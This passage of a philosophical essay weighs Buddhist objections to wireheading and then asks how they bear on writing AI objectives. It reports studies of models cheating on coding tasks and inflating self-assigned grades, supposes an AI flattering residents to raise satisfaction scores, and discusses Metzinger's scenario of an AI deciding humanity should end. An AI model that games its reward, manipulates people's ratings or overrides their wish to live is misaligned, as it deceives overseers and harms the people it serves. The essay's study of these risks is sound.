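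None of this is a reason to refuse a device that leaves its user willing to help. In November 2005 the Dalai Lama told a large meeting of neuroscientists in Washington that he would be "the first patient" for a treatment that removed negative emotions. Scientific American's *Meditations on the Brain* adds that he was only half joking when he said that, if a small electrical jolt could free him of negative emotion, he wouldn't need to meditate for hours each day. In Ganguli's *Dalai Drama Averted?*, the remark is about surgery to remove hatred and jealousy. Removing harmful emotions need not add any bliss, so his answer doesn't endorse wireheading. But it shows that a leading Mahāyāna Buddhist didn't object to a technical shortcut as such, and he could have spent the hours it saved on other people.

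Whether craving-free stimulation would have the same effect is an empirical question. Pearce's talk *The Abolitionist Project* (2007) contains evidence on both sides. He says that wireheads, human or not, don't want to raise young, and that direct stimulation makes them insensitive to what happens around them. This may not apply to the third device, because existing electrodes seem to work mainly by causing strong wanting, which that device removes. He also describes *hyperthymic* people, who are exceptionally happy all the time without being manic. They are typically energetic and productive, so lasting happiness evidently doesn't prevent people from getting things done. However, their happiness still rises and falls with events, while the user's would not.

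### Everyone takes the device

In the second case, everyone is offered craving-free stimulation and accepts it. Machines grow the food, repair the electrodes and look after the users' bodies. The woman can no longer object that her sister needs her, because her sister is in bliss too, and nobody else is left for her to help.

Compassion might then even recommend the device. If suffering should be removed wherever it occurs, a bodhisattva who could offer everyone a working device would have reason to do so, because withholding it would leave them to suffer.

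Pearce has developed *abolitionism*, the proposal to use biotechnology to end suffering in all sentient life, since his 1995 manifesto *The Hedonistic Imperative*. He calls it a blueprint for the Buddha's wish "May all that have life be delivered from suffering" in *A World Without Suffering?* (Pearce 2009), and in his 2007 talk he says a scientifically enlightened Buddhist ought to support it. A Buddhist may think the eightfold path is a surer route, but has no objection in principle to a technology that works.

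Pearce considers electrodes, drugs and genetic engineering as ways to produce bliss. He doesn't favour electrodes for the near future, because people in uniform bliss would stop responding to the world and wouldn't raise the next generation. He would rather change the genes that set a person's usual level of happiness. On a scale where human experience now runs from −10 to +10 and zero is neutral, he suggests it might one day run from +70 to +100. Burning a hand would lower someone's happiness from, say, 95 to 75, which would be enough to make them pull it away. People could still love their children, do science and prefer Mozart to Beethoven.

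He also thinks people might eventually leave everything dull or unpleasant to computers and robots and enjoy unbroken bliss, which is very close to the second case. In the 2025 interview, he calls it morally repugnant to enter Nozick's experience machine while the world has such serious problems, but he sees nothing wrong with it "once our ethical duties have been discharged". So an enthusiast for engineered happiness would judge the two cases the same way as someone guided by compassion.

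A Buddhist could object that Pearce leaves desire in place. He says we can abolish suffering and keep our desires, and that ending desire might make society stagnate. Someone who counts craving itself as dukkha will say that people at +70 who crave +100 still have dukkha. But this objection applies to his preferred method, not to stimulation without craving. A Buddhist could also say that true compassion frees people from ignorance and doesn't merely make them comfortable. She would again have to explain how ignorance harms someone without craving or pain.

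The more important question is who counts as "everyone". A bodhisattva cares about all sentient beings, so the second case doesn't arise until the suffering of animals has been dealt with too. Pearce accepts this. He wants people to stop eating meat, and later to manage whole ecosystems with computers and alter predators so that they no longer hurt their prey. If users of the device leave billions of wild animals to starve, they are in the same position as the woman who left her sister.

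Pearce points out that the plan to hand unpleasant work over to machines assumes that they can avoid damage without feeling pain. He doubts that conventional computers will ever be conscious in an interesting way, but admits that people dispute this. If the machines that maintained the bliss were suffering, compassion would rule out the arrangement.

### Consent and particular people

Some people would refuse the offer. Pearce says that he and his fellow transhumanists don't want to force anyone to be perpetually happy. When somebody asked the Dalai Lama whether patients in dire need should have to take antidepressants, he answered "Never forced", though he thought they could be persuaded.

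This answer is surprisingly hard to get from Śāntideva's argument. If suffering has no owner, nobody has a special right to keep theirs, and Śāntideva asks what restriction there could be on removing it. Garfield notes that Goodman and Siderits both cite a verse in which Śāntideva gives himself up for others as support for a consequentialist reading. On that reading, consent matters only because it affects how much people suffer, for instance because they would live in fear of having electrodes forced on them. To give consent more weight, a Buddhist has to treat respect for persons as a limit on what she may do out of compassion, much as the precept against killing rules out ending suffering by extinction. I think she should, but this limit protects only people who refuse the electrodes and gives her no reason to refuse them herself.

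Consent also has to last. Someone on permanent stimulation would beg to be reconnected if it stopped, and someone on craving-free stimulation wouldn't mind whatever happened, so we could learn little from either reaction about whether they had chosen well. One precaution would be to switch the device off every few years, wait until the user's ordinary feelings had returned, and ask again. This check isn't possible with genetic engineering, because parents decide before the child exists. Pearce replies, rightly, that all reproduction is already a gamble with a child's genes, which is a reason not to hold engineered happiness to a standard that ordinary parents don't meet.

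Care for particular people makes more difference. Suppose the woman's daughter refuses the device, and a robot looks after her very well. She may still miss her mother. If so, she needs her mother in particular, and helpful machines don't release the woman from that obligation, so she is back in the first case. The condition that nobody needs help is therefore much harder to meet than it would be if people needed only food and nursing.

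If the daughter accepts the device too, neither of them is lonely, and compassion gives no reason to object. The woman may still feel that something has gone wrong if they never speak to each other again. In that case, like Flanagan, she values the relationship itself and not only the absence of suffering. She can't derive that value from Śāntideva's argument, because he asks her to treat her daughter's suffering like anyone else's.

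## Can the objection guide the design of AI objectives?

Suppose the engineer stops selling devices to individuals and builds an AI system to look after a whole town. Someone has to write its objective, the quantity that the system is meant to maximise or minimise. This could go wrong in three ways. The system might raise its own reward without helping the town. It might maximise the residents' pleasure or reported satisfaction by putting everyone on permanent stimulation. Or it might leave the town with no residents, since that is the surest way to minimise suffering.

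In each case the system scores well on its own measure while doing badly at what we wanted. But Buddhist objections to bliss concern creatures that feel and crave, so they apply much better to some of these cases than to others.

### Cheating for a reward nobody feels

Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, found that nearly every model in a test of 20 hard programming tasks tried to cheat by obtaining the answer instead of working it out. Gui thinks models learn this shortcut when their training tasks leak answers. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports cheating rates from zero, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to 13.9 per cent, for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

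Africa and Ting, whose language models graded their own summaries, also prove that a system that maximises reward will tamper with it every time if tampering always earns the full reward and honest work earns less on average. The proof needs no assumption about feelings. In a second version of their experiment, the models still graded themselves, but the reward depended on how good the summaries really were. Even then, the models' grades exceeded their true scores by about 0.55 out of 1. The gap was about 0.92 when the grades were the reward, so control over the reward made the overrating much worse.

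"Craving" is at most an analogy for this behaviour. Like the leper at his embers, the system maximizes a signal at the expense of what the signal was for. But craving in the Buddhist sense follows feeling, and this behaviour can be explained without assuming that the models feel anything, because training makes a model more likely to repeat whatever was rewarded.

The analogy doesn't suggest a remedy either. Buddhists treat craving by training the mind that has it, whereas Africa and Ting recommend taking the reward out of the system's control. Doing so reduced how much their two small models inflated their grades. They warn that a more capable model might still inflate its grades for other reasons, such as influencing whether its developers release it. Meditation teachers have no special insight into such incentives. A cheating system is also bad because it leaves the work undone, such as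 clearing a town's drains, and no one needs a Buddhist premise to see that.

### Would a machine in permanent bliss be happy?

A Buddhist might still wonder whether an AI system that took control of its own reward would be in bliss, if it could feel.

Daswani and Leike (2015), in *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, offer a formula that seems to give a Buddhist answer. They set aside the question of whether machines are conscious. In their terms, a system's pleasure is its reward, but its happiness depends on how the reward compares with what it expected:

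happiness = reward now + discount × new estimate of future rewards − old estimate

The estimates are the system's own, and the discount is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose a wireheaded system gets a reward of 10 at every step, with a discount factor of 0.9. Once it has learned that this will continue, it values its future at 10 + 9 + 8.1 + … = 100. Its happiness at each step is the reward of 10, plus the discounted value of what follows, 90, minus the 100 it expected, which is zero. Daswani and Leike prove more generally that a system with perfect knowledge of its world has an expected happiness of zero.

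The formula also covers the beginning and end of the bliss. When a system that expected no reward learns that it will get 10 at every step from now on, its happiness is 10 + 90 − 0 = 100. After that, it is neither happy nor unhappy while the reward continues. If somebody later cuts off the reward for good, its happiness is 0 + 0 − 100 = −100. This closely resembles the Buddhist picture of a pleasure that thrills when it arrives, doesn't satisfy while it lasts and hurts when it ends.

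But a Buddhist should not adopt the definition, because Buddhists count plain pain as dukkha whether or not the sufferer expected it. If we replace the reward of 10 with a punishment of −10, a system that fully expects it has a happiness of −10 − 90 + 100, which is also zero. By this measure, lifelong bliss and lifelong torture are both neutral if fully expected. This follows from one of Daswani and Leike's requirements, that adding the same amount to every reward should not change happiness.

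The evidence for the definition is also thin. Daswani and Leike tested it on data from a smartphone experiment in which 18,420 people won and lost points and rated their happiness. Its predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.56 on average. A model that equated happiness with reward did about as well, at 0.59, and Daswani and Leike call the result inconclusive.

They also point out that a system could keep itself happy by being permanently pessimistic. If it always expected no reward, a constant reward of 10 would give it a happiness of 10 at every step. They add that such a system wouldn't act sensibly. But if the woman objected that her bliss would fade as she got used to it, the engineer could still use the idea to build a device that reset her expectations every few seconds. She could reply that she would then be wrong about her future at every moment of her life. That is an objection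 to being deceived, and it doesn't depend on whether bliss lasts.

### Scoring the town

The residents do have feelings, so a designer can try to write the Buddhist objection into the objective. Suppose the system must choose among four arrangements for the town, and predicts how much pleasure, pain and craving each resident would have under each one. The numbers are invented.

| Arrangement | Pleasure | Pain | Craving | Pleasure minus pain | Pain plus craving |
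|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary life | 5 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 7 |
| Permanent stimulation | 10 | 0 | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| Craving-free stimulation | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Nobody alive | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A system that maximises pleasure minus pain will choose one of the two devices, but its objective gives it no reason to prefer either, even though permanent stimulation could leave the whole town dreading a power cut.

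Asking the residents how satisfied they are would not help, because someone on permanent stimulation would give the highest rating. The system could also raise the ratings without changing anything else, for instance by flattering people before it asks or by making complaints tedious to file. It would then be cheating again, this time by manipulating the people whose ratings are used to measure its performance.

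Two Buddhist premises give the designer a reason to penalise craving: pleasure feeds craving without satisfying it, and a mind governed by craving is never safe from pain. Minimising pain alone would not be enough, because both devices and the empty town score zero. When the system minimises pain plus craving, ordinary life scores better than permanent stimulation (7 against 9, where lower is better). Craving-free stimulation and the empty town still score better than both, at 0.

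Even the ranking of ordinary life above permanent stimulation depends on how bad craving is compared with pain. If each point of craving counts as *w* points of pain, ordinary life totals 3 + 4*w* and permanent stimulation totals 9*w*, so ordinary life has the lower total only if *w* is more than 0.6. A Buddhist who thinks that craving is itself dukkha may accept a weight that high. But if a craving that is always met harms people only through fear and conflict, *w* should be small for residents who trust the device and want nothing else, and the system would connect them to it.

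The obvious repair is to count pleasure again, so that the system maximises pleasure minus pain minus *w* times craving. Ordinary life then scores higher than an empty town only if *w* is less than 0.5, and higher than permanent stimulation only if *w* is more than 1.6. No value of *w* meets both conditions, so a designer with these scores can't protect ordinary life from both alternatives by adjusting how much craving counts. It would be possible if the residents were happier. For example, if ordinary life scored 8 for pleasure, 1 for pain and 2 for craving, any *w* between about 0.43 and 3.5 would work.

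No such adjustment could work against craving-free stimulation, which has more pleasure than ordinary life and less pain and craving. Any formula that rewards pleasure and penalises pain and craving will therefore rank it higher, whatever the weights. To keep an AI from replacing ordinary life with such stimulation, a designer has to include something other than how people feel and what they crave.

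### An empty town

An objective that counts only bad things gives an empty town the best possible score, which is the old objection to negative utilitarianism. In *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism* (2017), the philosopher Thomas Metzinger describes a thought experiment in which an AI system reaches this conclusion out of kindness. The system is far more intelligent than we are, knows more about ethics, and respects the values we gave it. It sees that conscious life on Earth involves a great deal of suffering and that nobody can suffer from not existing. It also sees that evolution has given us a strong bias towards continuing to exist, which prevents us from agreeing. It concludes that it would be best if there were no more of us, and acts on that. Metzinger doesn't recommend this outcome.

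This system isn't cheating, since it would reach the same conclusion even if its designers took its reward out of its control, as Africa and Ting advise. When people say they like being alive, it can attribute what they say to the bias. A Buddhist can't easily object to that, because the Buddha told the wanderer Māgaṇḍiya that he was mistaken to think himself well. Anyone who gives an AI system the premise that people can be wrong about their own happiness should also specify how sure it must be before it overrules them.

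Including the premise that everything with causes is unsatisfactory in an AI's objective would make matters worse. Every living resident, even an awakened one, would count as suffering to some degree, and only an empty town would score zero for suffering. Secular Buddhists can't reply that the residents would only be reborn elsewhere, so they have more reason than traditional Buddhists to keep this premise out of the objective and to say explicitly that good lives are worth something.

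### Are the safeguards Buddhist?

Three conditions would protect ordinary life: the system must have people's consent, they must understand what it is doing, and they must remain able to decide and act.

A designer has to treat consent as a limit on what the system may do, not as one more value to add up. If the system simply added 3 points for living by one's own choice, ordinary life would rise from 2 to 5 on the scale of pleasure minus pain, and the system would still force everyone onto a device that scores 10. The system could also manufacture consent, because anyone on permanent stimulation would agree to more of it. Only agreement from someone the system hasn't yet altered or worn down should count. A Buddhist can accept all this, but her reason is respect for persons, which many non-Buddhists share.

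Understanding is a more plausibly Buddhist goal, since Buddhists trace craving to ignorance, but ignorance seems harmless once a device has removed the craving. Understanding also matters in the town because the zero in the craving column is only a prediction. The system may have measured the wrong thing, or the device may work on most people and torment a few who can't explain what is wrong. Residents who know what the device should do, and can notice when it doesn't, can help catch the system's mistakes. Understanding is then a means again, but one that people need for as long as the system can be wrong.

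The ability to decide and act is harder to fit into a Buddhist account of what matters. A Buddhist can value it because people need it to help others, but that reason would not require every resident to stay active in a town where nobody needed help.

The conditions keep ordinary life available to those who want it, but they do not show that such a life is better than craving-free stimulation. Under them, a resident who understood the device, agreed to it and stayed active would be free to use it.

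They also protect people already alive better than the future of the town. A patient system like Metzinger's could persuade people not to have children. If everyone agreed, the town would be empty in about a century, without the system having killed, deceived or coerced anyone. The precept against killing wouldn't forbid this. To object, a Buddhist would have to say that a life like the one Baker's walker beside the lake has is good enough to be worth starting, which means giving weight to something besides suffering.

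### Holding goals lightly

Since every formula so far fails somewhere, a Buddhist might stop looking for the right one and ask how firmly an AI system should hold any goal. Laukkonen, Inglis and colleagues (2025) take this approach in *Contemplative Wisdom for Superalignment*. They worry about a system that fixates on one goal, like a climber so set on reaching the summit of Everest that he steps over an injured climber.

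They propose building four principles into AI systems. *Mindfulness* means the system monitors its own processes and catches harmful subgoals early. *Emptiness* means it treats its goals and beliefs as provisional. *Non-duality* means it draws no strict boundary between itself and others, and *boundless care* means it is concerned for the flourishing of all beings equally. They sketch how each principle might work mathematically. For emptiness, a number α controls how much a system relies on its prior beliefs and goals, and a lower α makes it revise them more readily. A developer could also write the principles into a "constitution", a list of rules that a model uses to criticise and revise its own answers, or reward a model for reasoning in accordance with them.

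They have tested only the simplest version, putting the principles in a prompt. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o 100 prompts from AILuminate, a benchmark of harmful requests, with and without added instructions. GPT-4o also graded the answers.

| Added instructions | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 59.4 |
| Emptiness | 64.7 |
| Prior relaxation | 68.9 |
| Mindfulness | 69.4 |
| Non-duality | 71.3 |
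| Boundless care | 71.6 |
| All four principles | 74.7 |

All four principles together produced a large gain, nearly one standard deviation, while emptiness alone made no statistically significant difference. When someone asked for the easiest way to impugn a person's moral character, the plain model gave some advice, but the model with all four principles suggested seeking understanding instead.

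But the scores are hard to interpret. Forty per cent of each score depended on the answer's wisdom, empathy and constructive guidance, and a model told to be compassionate will produce compassionate-sounding text. The same model also wrote and judged the answers. And it isn't clear that the Buddhist content made the difference. "Prior relaxation", which Laukkonen and colleagues describe as a structured form of emptiness, consists mostly of questions about the model's biases, possible harms and the limits of its knowledge. Any ethics teacher might ask the same questions, and they worked better than the instruction to see all beliefs as lacking a fixed essence. A fair test would include an equally long prompt telling the model in everyday words to be careful and kind.

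The experiment also can't show what such a system would do with the town, since refusing a harmful request is very different from deciding how people should live. The proposed rules are better evidence of that than the scores. One rule makes relief of suffering the "foundational criterion" for interpreting the others. Under another, the system should treat its directives as guidelines that depend on context. A system that followed both might treat its rule against ending lives as flexible and its aim of ending suffering as fixed, when it should do the reverse.

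Laukkonen and colleagues intend something less crude. They say that some suffering is necessary for longer-term goals, such as bringing up a child, and they want emptiness to apply to every goal, including this one. But in a more speculative passage they suggest that an advanced system might come to see good and bad experiences as the direct embodiment of value. If it did, it would have a strong reason to recommend craving-free stimulation to everybody. A system that is about to do something drastic should hold its goals lightly, but it should hold firmly to the few rules that are there to stop it.

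### Machines that don't suffer

If the system that runs the town can suffer, compassion has to extend to it too. In *Functionally Effective Conscious AI Without Suffering*, Agarwal and Edelman (2020) ask how engineers could build a conscious machine that doesn't suffer. They expect companies to build conscious machines if consciousness makes machines work better, whatever the ethical consequences.

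Agarwal and Edelman start from another of Metzinger's ideas, that a being suffers when it is in a bad state that it can't escape and that it experiences as its own. This suggests four remedies. One is to build a machine with no model of itself, and another is to build one that doesn't mind bad states. They reject both, because a machine needs to know where it stands in the world and to prefer success to failure. A third is to make the machine constantly aware that its self is only a model, but they think keeping track of the processing behind that model would slow the machine down.

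They prefer to train the machine to identify with bare awareness, the simple fact of knowing that accompanies every experience. Ordinarily it would identify with the self in its model. Bad states would still occur and guide its behaviour, but they wouldn't happen to anyone in particular. They compare this with what Buddhists and others have long sought through meditation.

A machine like this would resemble an awakened person with a splinter more than a user of the bliss device, because it would still have pain and learn from it. This is an advantage, and Agarwal and Edelman cite simulations in which artificial agents did better when good and bad feelings alternated than when they had only good feelings. The simulations also give a small reason to worry about how well anyone would learn in constant bliss.

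They also suggest two alternatives. One is to expand the machine's self-model to include the part that assigns rewards and penalties, so that a penalty would no longer seem to come from outside. The other is to switch the self-model off during routine work and turn it on only for difficult decisions.

Nobody has built any of this, and Agarwal and Edelman leave open whether it would prevent suffering without making the machine worse at its job. It would also be very difficult to check whether the machine was suffering. They propose to teach it about the nature of consciousness, perhaps using their own paper as one of the readings, and a machine trained on such material would probably describe itself as free from suffering whether it was or not. The same problem arises for people on the device, but a doctor can at least compare what they say with what is known about human brains. Until somebody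 finds a better test, the design does not justify giving a possibly conscious machine a miserable job.

### What other people could accept

An AI system for a whole town has to serve people who don't share the designer's religion. Laukkonen and colleagues expect to be accused of smuggling religion into AI. They answer that mindfulness courses already teach contemplative ideas in secular form, and they call for open scrutiny so that no one imposes a single metaphysical system.

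This answer works for some of their principles. Anyone can accept that a system should monitor itself for mistakes. As they point out, emptiness is almost obvious when applied to an AI system, because its picture of the world is an approximation produced by training. But the principle that there is "no fundamental separation between 'self' and 'other'" is a claim about reality that many residents would deny.

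*PRISM* (Diamond, 2025) gives such ideas a smaller role. The proposed system would consider a decision from seven human worldviews, ranging from concern for survival to nondual thinking, and look for an answer that doesn't sacrifice any of them disproportionately. Non-Buddhists could more easily accept a Buddhist-sounding view as one of seven than as the foundation of the whole system. But this balancing protects ordinary life only if some of the worldviews give weight to more than feelings. If all seven counted only pleasure, pain and craving, craving-free stimulation would rank highest under each of them.

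The most widely acceptable premises in the traditional argument are about how people react to pleasure. You don't have to be a Buddhist to believe that people can want something more and more while enjoying it less, or that a person who can't bear to lose something is vulnerable. Most people also agree that relieving severe suffering is more urgent than adding to the pleasure of people who are already well off. By contrast, someone who isn't a Buddhist has no reason to accept that everything conditioned is unsatisfactory, or that nobody really owns their suffering.

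The claim that people are better off without craving is harder to classify. An alcoholic may readily agree, but a widow who longs for her husband may not want to be cured of her longing. She would be right to fear a system that scored her grief as severe craving and looked for a remedy. Many people think that caring intensely about a few things is part of a good life.

A designer using the Buddhist account of craving would do better to treat craving as a warning sign than as a target. The woman with the electrode in her thalamus begged others to limit her access to it, and a system could watch for similar but milder signs. If residents use a service more every month but enjoy it less and keep saying they wish they could stop, someone other than the system should investigate, whatever the satisfaction scores are. The system should not earn a reward for making the warning go away, because it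 could do that not only by improving the service but also by persuading people that they don't want to stop, or by offering to remove the craving.
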